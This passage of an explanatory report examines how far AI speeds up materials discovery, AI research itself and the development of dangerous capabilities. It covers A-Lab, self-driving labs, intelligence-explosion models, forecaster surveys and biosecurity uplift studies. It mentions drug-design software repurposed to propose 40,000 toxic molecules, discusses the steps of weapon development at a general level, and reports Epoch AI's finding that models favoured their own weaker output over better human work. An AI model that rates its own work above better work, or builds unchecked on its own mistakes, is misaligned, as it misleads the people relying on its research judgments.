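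A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days and, by the corrected count, made 36 of its 57 target materials. Thirty of the 36 came from recipes modelled on the literature. Most failures involved reactions too slow for the lab's standard four hours of heating. People made two more targets by regrinding some of these samples and heating them to higher temperatures.

The original paper reported 41 new compounds, plus two made with human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, in which some elements share positions at random. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have almost the same X-ray pattern, and Leeman and colleagues argued that the automated analysis was not yet reliable enough to tell which one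 had formed.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team acknowledged that "new" had only meant new to the lab's prediction software. A manual reanalysis of the patterns, checked by outside reviewers, confirmed 36 compounds and left four uncertain. The team still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas its critics would want proof that such a compound differs from known ones. A-Lab therefore shows that robots can make about two predicted compounds a day, but it isn't evidence that they discover new ones.

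*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers used an electric arc to melt together the elements of 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed ordered crystals of the intended composition, and three of these were new to science. The table compares these results with those from A-Lab and from earlier tests that the paper cites, by Gautier's, Narayan's and Prein's groups.

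| Test | Compounds tried | Made | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier | 16 | 15 | One chemical family that chemists understand well |
| Narayan | 15 | 0 | Sulfides and selenides |
| Prein | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven were already known |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | Includes disordered versions |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Three of the eight were already known |

The results range from none to nearly all, so a laboratory's choice of predictions matters a lot. Di Gianluca and colleagues found three checks that would have helped. One estimates whether elements are likely to share positions, another whether the compound lies below the hull formed by its competitors, and the last whether the crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate. Of the 34 compounds, 11 passed all three checks. Eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. A computer can run these checks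 before a laboratory tries to make a compound, and two of them use machine learning, so AI could prevent a lot of wasted laboratory work. But the researchers chose this combination using the same 34 compounds, so it may work less well on others.

### Finding a useful property

Most stable compounds have no obvious use. In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026), Li, Rong and colleagues searched for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. Their agent, ElementsClaw, combines a language model that reads papers with a large neural network that predicts the properties of crystals. The agent first collected 158 materials that experiments had shown to be superconductors and 385 that experiments had ruled out. The team used these to train a classifier, which screened 2.4 million crystals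 in 28 hours of computing on graphics processors and flagged 68,000 as likely superconductors.

With the agent's guidance, the researchers made and measured four new superconductors, with critical temperatures between 2.5 and 6.5 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Niobium-titanium, the alloy in the magnets of most hospital MRI scanners, superconducts below about 9 kelvin, so none of the four is an obvious improvement. But they show that the agent can lead chemists to real superconductors, which goes beyond the aims of GNoME and A-Lab.

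The gap between 68,000 candidates and four measured materials is typical. At A-Lab's pace, a laboratory would need about 88 years to make all 68,000, even if every one could exist. Li and colleagues think deciding what to make is the main bottleneck. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, agrees. Zheng (2026) reports in *“AI能解题不等于推动数学前进” 诺奖、菲尔兹奖得主热议AI* ("Nobel and Fields laureates debate AI") that Yaghi wants researchers to study systematically how scientists choose what to make, test and develop. AI could help by recording failed attempts and know-how, which rarely appear in papers.

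### How a self-driving lab chooses its next experiment

Once a laboratory has a promising material, it has to find the best way to make it. Most self-driving labs use Bayesian optimisation for this. A statistical model takes the results so far and predicts, for every untested option, an expected result μ and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small close to options the lab has already tested and large far away from them. One common rule then picks the option with the highest score:

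$$\text{score} = \mu + \kappa\,\sigma$$

The number κ sets how much the lab values exploring the unknown. Suppose a lab wants to know the best temperature for heating a thin film. It has tried 100, 140 and 180 °C, and the films scored 40, 62 and 55 points for quality. The model now makes these predictions:

| Temperature | Expected quality (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Score with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
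| 120 °C | 54 | 5 | 64 |
| 155 °C | 64 | 4 | 72 |
| 220 °C | 48 | 15 | 78 |

The lab tries 220 °C next. It expects a mediocre film there, but it knows so little about that region that an excellent one is possible. If the film scores only 45, the uncertainty at 220 °C almost disappears and 155 °C becomes the top choice for the next round. The lab would have chosen 155 °C first if it had used κ = 1 or expected improvement, another popular rule, which ranks options by how much they should beat the current best on average. Here that is 2.8 points for 155 °C and 1.4 for 220 °C.

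AutoBot, a self-driving lab at Berkeley Lab, searched for ways to make good films of perovskites, crystals that are promising for lamps and lasers. It varied the heating temperature and time, the humidity and the timing of one chemical treatment, which allowed more than 5,000 combinations. AutoBot tested about 1% of them in a few weeks, and by then further experiments hardly changed its predictions. Berkeley Lab estimates that a manual search would have taken up to a year. AutoBot also found that good films can form at up to 25% humidity, which a factory can maintain without strict controls.

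### The acceleration factor

To measure how much such a method helps, researchers compare it with a reference method and count the experiments that each needs to reach the same result:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{AI}}}$$

If a random search takes 60 experiments to find a film of a certain quality and the AI-guided search takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. Six is also the median factor in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025). The values they collected range from 1.3 to 100.

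Much of this range comes from what the AI is compared with. Most studies use a random search, which is easy to run, but experts don't work that way. The figure of 1.3 comes from a comparison with people, who needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a reaction, while the algorithm needed ten. That problem had only one setting to adjust, and people do worse when there are many. In a test with ten settings, 50 expert chemists did better than the algorithm in the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

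The acceleration factor also depends on the target. One self-driving lab had a factor of 18 when the target was the best result of the reference search, and 56 when it was the better result that the AI had found. The record of 100 comes from a simulated search based on earlier measurements. Of the 33 cases that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven used new physical experiments for both methods. Their median is 18, higher than the median for all 33, so simulated searches don't seem to be inflating the overall figure. But the sample is small, and laboratories may prefer to run such costly comparisons on problems that suit their method.

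An acceleration factor also does not account for the rest of the project. By Scott and colleagues' figures, even if all of discovery became six times faster, a new material would reach the market only about two years sooner.

### Faster tests and bigger libraries

In 2023, physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found a way to steer the light of an LED, which might one day let cheap LEDs replace lasers in scanners and self-driving cars. They expected to spend years refining it. The laboratory's *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* describes how they then connected three AI programs to their optical equipment. One simplified the existing data, the second chose and ran experiments, and the third looked for equations that explained the results. After 300 experiments in about five hours, the lab steered the light four times as effectively as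 before at the best angles, and 2.2 times as effectively on average across a range of 74 degrees.

The fourfold figure measures how well the light was steered, not how much time the AI saved, and the "years" were the team's own expectation. The result also depended heavily on the kind of experiment, since this lab ran one a minute, while A-Lab had to heat each powder for hours. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (a 2026 review) lists high temperatures and multi-step fabrication among the main obstacles to scaling up automated experiments.

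Other researchers prefer to test a huge number of samples at once instead of carefully selecting them one after another. A megalibrary is a chip covered with tiny samples that all differ in composition or size. Northwestern University's *Megalibraries in pole position for autonomous discovery over self-driving labs* (2026) reports that the university's chemists searched thousands of combinations for a piezoelectric material, which generates electricity when pressed or bent. They then used the platform to design one that works at a chosen temperature, and had a promising candidate within hours.

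One reason this could work is that, in the review of self-driving labs, the advantage of a clever search over a random one peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then shrank. A laboratory that can test nearly everything therefore gains little from testing it in the right order. The two approaches can also support each other, since libraries produce the data that AI models need. At Peking University, 11 connected robot stations have made 50,000 perovskite solar cells while an AI model proposed the recipes, according to Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026). *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a lab called Rainbow that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals and then produced them at 30 times the original scale, which is a small step towards manufacturing.

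### The study that MIT disowned

These tests measure single searches. A company would also want to know how much more its whole laboratory produces with AI. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have measured this. He reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers discover 44% more materials, as The Decoder recounts in *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The study became widely known before any journal had accepted it.

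In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The 44% figure is therefore not evidence for or against AI, and neither are forecasts based on it.

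### From the laboratory to the market

Governments set out to speed up the whole process from discovery to deployment before the current AI models existed. The US Materials Genome Initiative of 2011 and its Chinese counterpart both aimed to halve the time it takes to bring a new material into use, but they have generally not met that goal. Faster discovery alone could not have achieved it, because most of that time goes into development, manufacturing and deployment.

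Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, shows how long those steps can take. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it with sticky tape in 2004. In October 2026, Geim predicted that more graphene-based materials would enter ordinary life over the next 15 years (Tu, 2026, *诺奖得主安德烈·海姆*, "Nobel laureate Andre Geim"). One of his examples is asphalt with a little graphene in it, which may cost 30% more but last about twice as long, so a road would need resurfacing every 10 to 15 years instead of every five to seven. Confirming that lifespan on a real road would take 10 to 15 years.

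More candidates don't help much with such problems. The chemist Jürgen Caro told Zhan that researchers already know over 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases or water, and that the task now is to keep these stable when exposed to moisture and impurities rather than find another 100,000. Yaghi, who pioneered these materials and is developing a machine that uses them to collect water from desert air, is more hopeful about AI. He blames the slow path to market on many rounds of trial and error guided by intuition, and expects that better choices could shorten the process considerably.

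Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University goes further, saying that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop may now take six months to three years. That would be 7 to 40 times faster. His claim is hard to reconcile with the missed goals of the two national programmes, unless he means the time to a working recipe rather than a certified product. He named no alloy that would settle the question.

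At a scientific forum in 2026, Novoselov said that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years but that he had seen no major breakthrough. Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society is more hopeful, and said at a press briefing for the World Materials Conference that AI screens materials efficiently, combines them in very imaginative ways and will fundamentally change how researchers develop them.

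It is too early to apply Novoselov's remark to commercial products, since at the usual pace a material that chemists first made in 2023 would reach its first commercial use around 2033. The remark is more convincing about laboratory results, because researchers can measure a material's properties soon after they make a sample. A room-temperature superconductor would be famous within weeks, but ElementsClaw's four superconductors all work only below 7 kelvin.

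## How much faster could research become?

Today's AI shortens most chip, drug and materials projects only a little, but AI is improving, and it increasingly helps improve itself. It can write better AI software, help design better chips to run on, and help build more of those chips. Each of these is a feedback loop, because better AI can make the next improvement sooner. One round of the software loop could take weeks, while a round that involves new chips takes years.

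### Better software

Software here means algorithms, training data, training methods and everything else that improves AI without extra computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that software improvements halve the computing power needed to train or run a language model of a given ability about every six months. If AI did all the research behind these improvements, each one would give a company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they could then find further improvements. But improvements get harder to find, so progress could either speed up or fizzle out.

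Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe this with a growth equation, which looks like this once its constants are combined:

$$\dot S = a\,\left(L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}$$

*S* is the level of software and *Ṡ* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into AI research, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* sets the scale. The exponent α describes how much extra thinking helps when computing power stays the same. A low λ means researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, and a high β means improvements quickly get harder to find.

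Once AI does all the research, *L* grows in proportion to *S*. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate *Ṡ*/*S* is then proportional to *S* to the power λα − β, so each doubling of software multiplies the speed of progress by:

$$2^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}=2^{\,p\,(1-1/r)},\qquad p=\lambda\alpha,\qquad r=\frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

The returns parameter *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the simplest version, *p* equals 1 and the factor is 2^(1−1/*r*). Each doubling then takes about 1.35 times as long as the last if *r* is 0.7, and about 0.89 times as long if *r* is 1.2. But Davidson and Houlden's median values, 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, give a *p* of 0.3, which makes both effects much weaker. The table shows how long ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) would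 take if the first took one month and *r* stayed constant.

| *r* | *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 8.6 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden therefore let *r* fall towards zero as software approaches a limit, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point.

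Nobody has measured *r* in a company whose researchers are all AI systems. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this estimate to 4, because efficiency gains and better training methods also make models more capable. They then lower it to 1.2, because computing power would no longer grow and returns usually get worse over time. All these corrections involve guesswork, and the resulting range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a loop that gradually slows down and one that accelerates sharply.

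Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. The extra speed alone would make software progress 5.5 times faster and the extra copies 2.8 times faster, or about 15 times in total. Estimates from AI researchers and other forecasters mostly range from 5 to 28 times, and Davidson and Houlden cautiously use a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year at that pace would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. After simulating many combinations of values, they estimate a chance of about 60% that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% for more than ten years, though they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

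The biggest uncertainty is probably how well thinking can replace experiments. In Eth and Davidson's equation, the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power. In Jones's model of research, it is closer to 0.5. With that value and two equally important inputs, unlimited thinking could at most double the speed of research if computing power for experiments stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms would also let a company run more experiments on the same chips and shorten training runs, which can otherwise take months. That would loosen the limit, but only if small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models.

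### Better chips, and more of them

A better chip design doesn't help AI researchers until a factory has made the chips and somebody has installed them. Most of the planned output of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is due about 25 months after tape-out. If AI software kept doubling every three months, the recent pace that Davidson and Houlden assume, it would double eight times during that wait. New manufacturing processes take even longer, usually a decade or more.

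Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, two of AlphaChip's inventors, is trying to shorten this loop by automating chip design, so that AI and the chips it runs on can improve each other faster. Automation would mainly shorten the months before tape-out. If one round of the loop takes 18 months of design and 25 months of manufacturing, testing and installation, instant design would make the loop 1.7 times as fast. Cheap, quick design could also let a company make a specialized chip for each kind of AI model, which would raise performance without a new manufacturing process.

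For now, AI companies gain computing power mainly by buying more chips, rather than better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold. More chips require more factories and power plants, which take one to three years to build even without permit delays.

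AI and robots might eventually build such factories with little human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of automated factories that can copy themselves in two years and use three quarters of their capacity to do so. Their number would double about every two and a half years. Chip plants would probably spread more slowly at first, because they need lithography machines that only a few companies can make.

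### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to all of research. They think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. That decade would begin when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They expect AI to reach that level within 20 years and think it could happen much sooner.

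Their argument starts from growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI could contribute grows about 25-fold a year. This growth comes partly from more computing power to run models and partly from models that need less of it. For instance, the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in less than three years. The table shows their estimates of yearly growth, now and in the decade after AI has caught up.

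| | Now | Later, conservative case | Later, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5-fold | No growth | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI research effort | At least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Human researchers | 4% | 4% | 4% |

In the conservative case, AI research effort grows ten million-fold over the decade. To estimate how much progress this would bring, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation much like the one for software:

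$$\frac{\dot T}{T} = k\,E^{\lambda}\,T^{-\beta}$$

*T* is the level of technology, *E* is research effort and *k* sets the scale. The values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β come from research by Bloom and colleagues on ideas getting harder to find. With 4% more researchers every year, technology then improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For progress to become ten times faster, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold. It then has to grow by 40% a year to hold that pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 620 times as much effort. Ten million times as much would be enough for more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

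MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that research also needs physical work. Somebody has to build laboratory equipment and pilot plants, some experiments can't start before others end, and drug trials in humans are hard to speed up. Extra thinking helps less the more of it there is. They allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative case. They expect AI to design experiments far more carefully, get more out of existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to run more experiments, at first by hiring people and later by using robots.

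In their footnotes, they credit the economist Phil Trammell with a serious objection. If researchers can split only some tasks among many workers, progress might rise with the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it. The ten-million-fold increase would then make progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. Once that growing difficulty is included, they write, the case "no longer seems clear". Their main equation also assumes that thinking and physical work are fairly good substitutes, the same assumption that makes the software forecast uncertain.

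Even if research as a whole becomes ten times faster, drug developers may see much less of the gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse count average progress across all fields, and they say mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on thinking or simulation could supply a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none. For drug and materials projects to go ten times faster, AI and robots would also have to speed up the testing and manufacturing that follow early research.

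### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI specialists, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and to members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science. It asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert said 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040, while the median superforecaster said 45% for 2040. Experts also expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI in 2030, up from 3% in 2022, but both sets of forecasts are about the adoption of AI rather than the speed of research.

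The panel's best-known result about the speed of AI progress came from a badly worded question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid. The updated version of its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges that the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

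The two numbers can differ a lot. An expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. An expert who answers 23% may therefore think rapid progress is quite unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a highly skilled professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a midpoint estimate of 2050. That is later than MacAskill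 and Moorhouse expect AI to catch up with human researchers, although the two milestones aren't identical.

However, forecasters are coming to expect bigger effects. The institute asked them to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

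The panel has also tended to underestimate how quickly AI improves at programming. The table compares two of its median expert forecasts with later events. The first comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a survey from late 2025.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
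| Longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success, in human working time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, asked more directly about acceleration in a pilot study shortly after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The participants were 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters. The study measured AI progress by effective compute, which combines larger training budgets with better algorithms. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would make progress at least three times as fast.

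The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When participants had to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. METR treats the results as only suggestive, since the sample was tiny and the experts weren't representative of the field. The medians are also much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, mainly because that figure assumes AI has already taken over all AI research.

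Economic forecasts make a century of progress in a decade look even less likely. If productivity grows by 1.25% a year, it rises about 3.5-fold in a century. Doing that in ten years would require growth of about 13% a year. Yet *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that experts expect the US economy to grow by only around 4% a year in a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These forecasters may be underestimating AI again, but growth also depends on slow physical and political processes, and the panel's record of predicting results on programming tests is little guide to how well it predicts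 those.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leading figures from the major Western AI companies have signed a statement that these companies could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, reports that some observers expect a rapid acceleration while others see AI as one more software tool.

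Google DeepMind gave the most direct evidence in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI already wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to the work, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above this trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

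Weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

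The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements, whereas a company can release more models without improving them faster. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, though. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could do a lot of useful work and still only keep progress steady. To find out how much AI contributes, the company would have to estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI.

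*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, which is closer to the bottleneck in the software loop. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A company that got 2.3 times as much out of its experiments would in effect have 2.3 times as much computing power for them. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, that would make software progress about 1.3 times faster.

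It is harder to test whether AI can choose which questions are worth studying, because researchers disagree. Anthropic built a test in which the AI has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

AI also still struggles with whole projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be a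 particular problem for a feedback loop, because a system that can't tell good research from bad will build on its own mistakes.

*TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test are compatible, since AI can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still write a poor report about the results. Together with Google DeepMind's figures, they suggest that AI already saves a lot of work in AI research, but that people remain a bottleneck. That could change within a year or two if AI's efficiency in choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months.

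### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and on open-ended tasks.

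Forecasts about medicine give this view some support. In its summer 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median expert forecast was 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Yet many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because so many of the deaths result from poverty and weak health systems. Some thought AI could help more by reducing poverty.

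One reply is that people can change institutions when the reward is large enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow factory permits would put a country at a major economic and military disadvantage, and that a country that waived them and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. The software loop also needs less outside cooperation, because a single company could run it on its own computers. AI itself could therefore improve very quickly even if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that hospitals and factories will adopt it slowly.

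But not every delay in medicine comes from an institution. In 2020, the key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 took place almost a month after Pfizer announced the phase 3 results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been partly because the FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Lawmakers could have abolished that notice period, but the trial would still have had to run until enough participants had caught the virus.

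## Does faster research bring dangerous capabilities sooner?

AI probably brings some dangerous capabilities sooner, but how much sooner depends on who is using it. It can save trained biologists weeks of planning, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, it gave novices little measurable benefit. Most of the evidence comes from biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself and a small amount could do enormous damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Black Death killed a third to half of Europe's population, and an engineered pathogen could be even deadlier.

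### The same tools for medicines and weapons

Drug-design software ranks molecules by the properties a chemist asks for, usually including low toxicity, but someone could ask for high toxicity instead. In 2022, researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had tried this as a warning, and that their software proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of the molecules, so the results were only predictions, like GNoME's list of 2.2 million crystals. Software that searches for materials has the same problem, since a lighter, tougher alloy can be used in missiles as well as airliners.

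Specialised design models used to require programming skills as well as knowledge of biology, which kept the number of users small. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, language-model agents can now carry out some of this design work by themselves, so more people could misuse the models. Agents also let experts test and improve far more designs.

### The asymmetry argument

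A medicine has to pass trials, get approval and go into mass production before it helps many people. Someone building a weapon needs no approval and may need only a small quantity. If AI mainly speeds up design, it could therefore shorten the path to a weapon more than to a medicine.

Suppose a weapon needs four years of laboratory work, like the drug in the earlier example, but only one year for everything else, compared with the drug's six. If laboratory work became four times faster, the weapon's total development time would fall from five years to two. Development would be 2.5 times faster, compared with 1.43 times for the drug.

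But this result depends on the assumption that everything after the laboratory takes only a year. If design took one year and the remaining steps four, AI would make the weapon only 1.18 times faster, which is less than for the drug. The argument therefore works only if the steps that AI speeds up take a larger share of the time for weapons than for medicines. People disagree about several of these steps:

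| Step | Why AI might shorten it | Why it might stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Models propose and rank candidates within hours | Many predictions are wrong, and known weapons need no new design |
| Laboratory work | Agents explain methods and help to find mistakes | Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing |
| Production | Agents help with planning | It takes equipment, materials and practice, and purchases can attract attention |
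| Testing | Better predictions could replace some tests | Without tests, nobody knows whether the weapon works |
| Delivery | Agents help with planning | Conditions outside a laboratory are hard to predict |

A group can skip testing, but it will then probably fail more often. If skipping tests cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%, the group would need ten attempts on average instead of two. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet nobody is known to have fallen ill when it released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. Still, an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a medicine has to work reliably in thousands of patients. This difference would remain even if weapons and medicines took equally long to develop.

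The argument is weaker for military materials and chips. Armies need them in large quantities, and a missile chip takes as long to manufacture as a phone chip. Scott and colleagues' figures for materials suggest that if discovery became six times faster, a civilian material would reach the market roughly 1.27 times as fast. If a military skipped the 2.5-year deployment stage both with and without AI, the same speedup in discovery would get it the material roughly 1.4 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about swarms of tiny drones, but those would require mass production too.

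### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Uplift is how much more people can do with AI help than without it. Concern about uplift for novices grew in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could use such abilities. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't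 getting the most out of them.

The results for laboratory work were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The five tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants were told only the goal of each task and had to work out the rest without human help.

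Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

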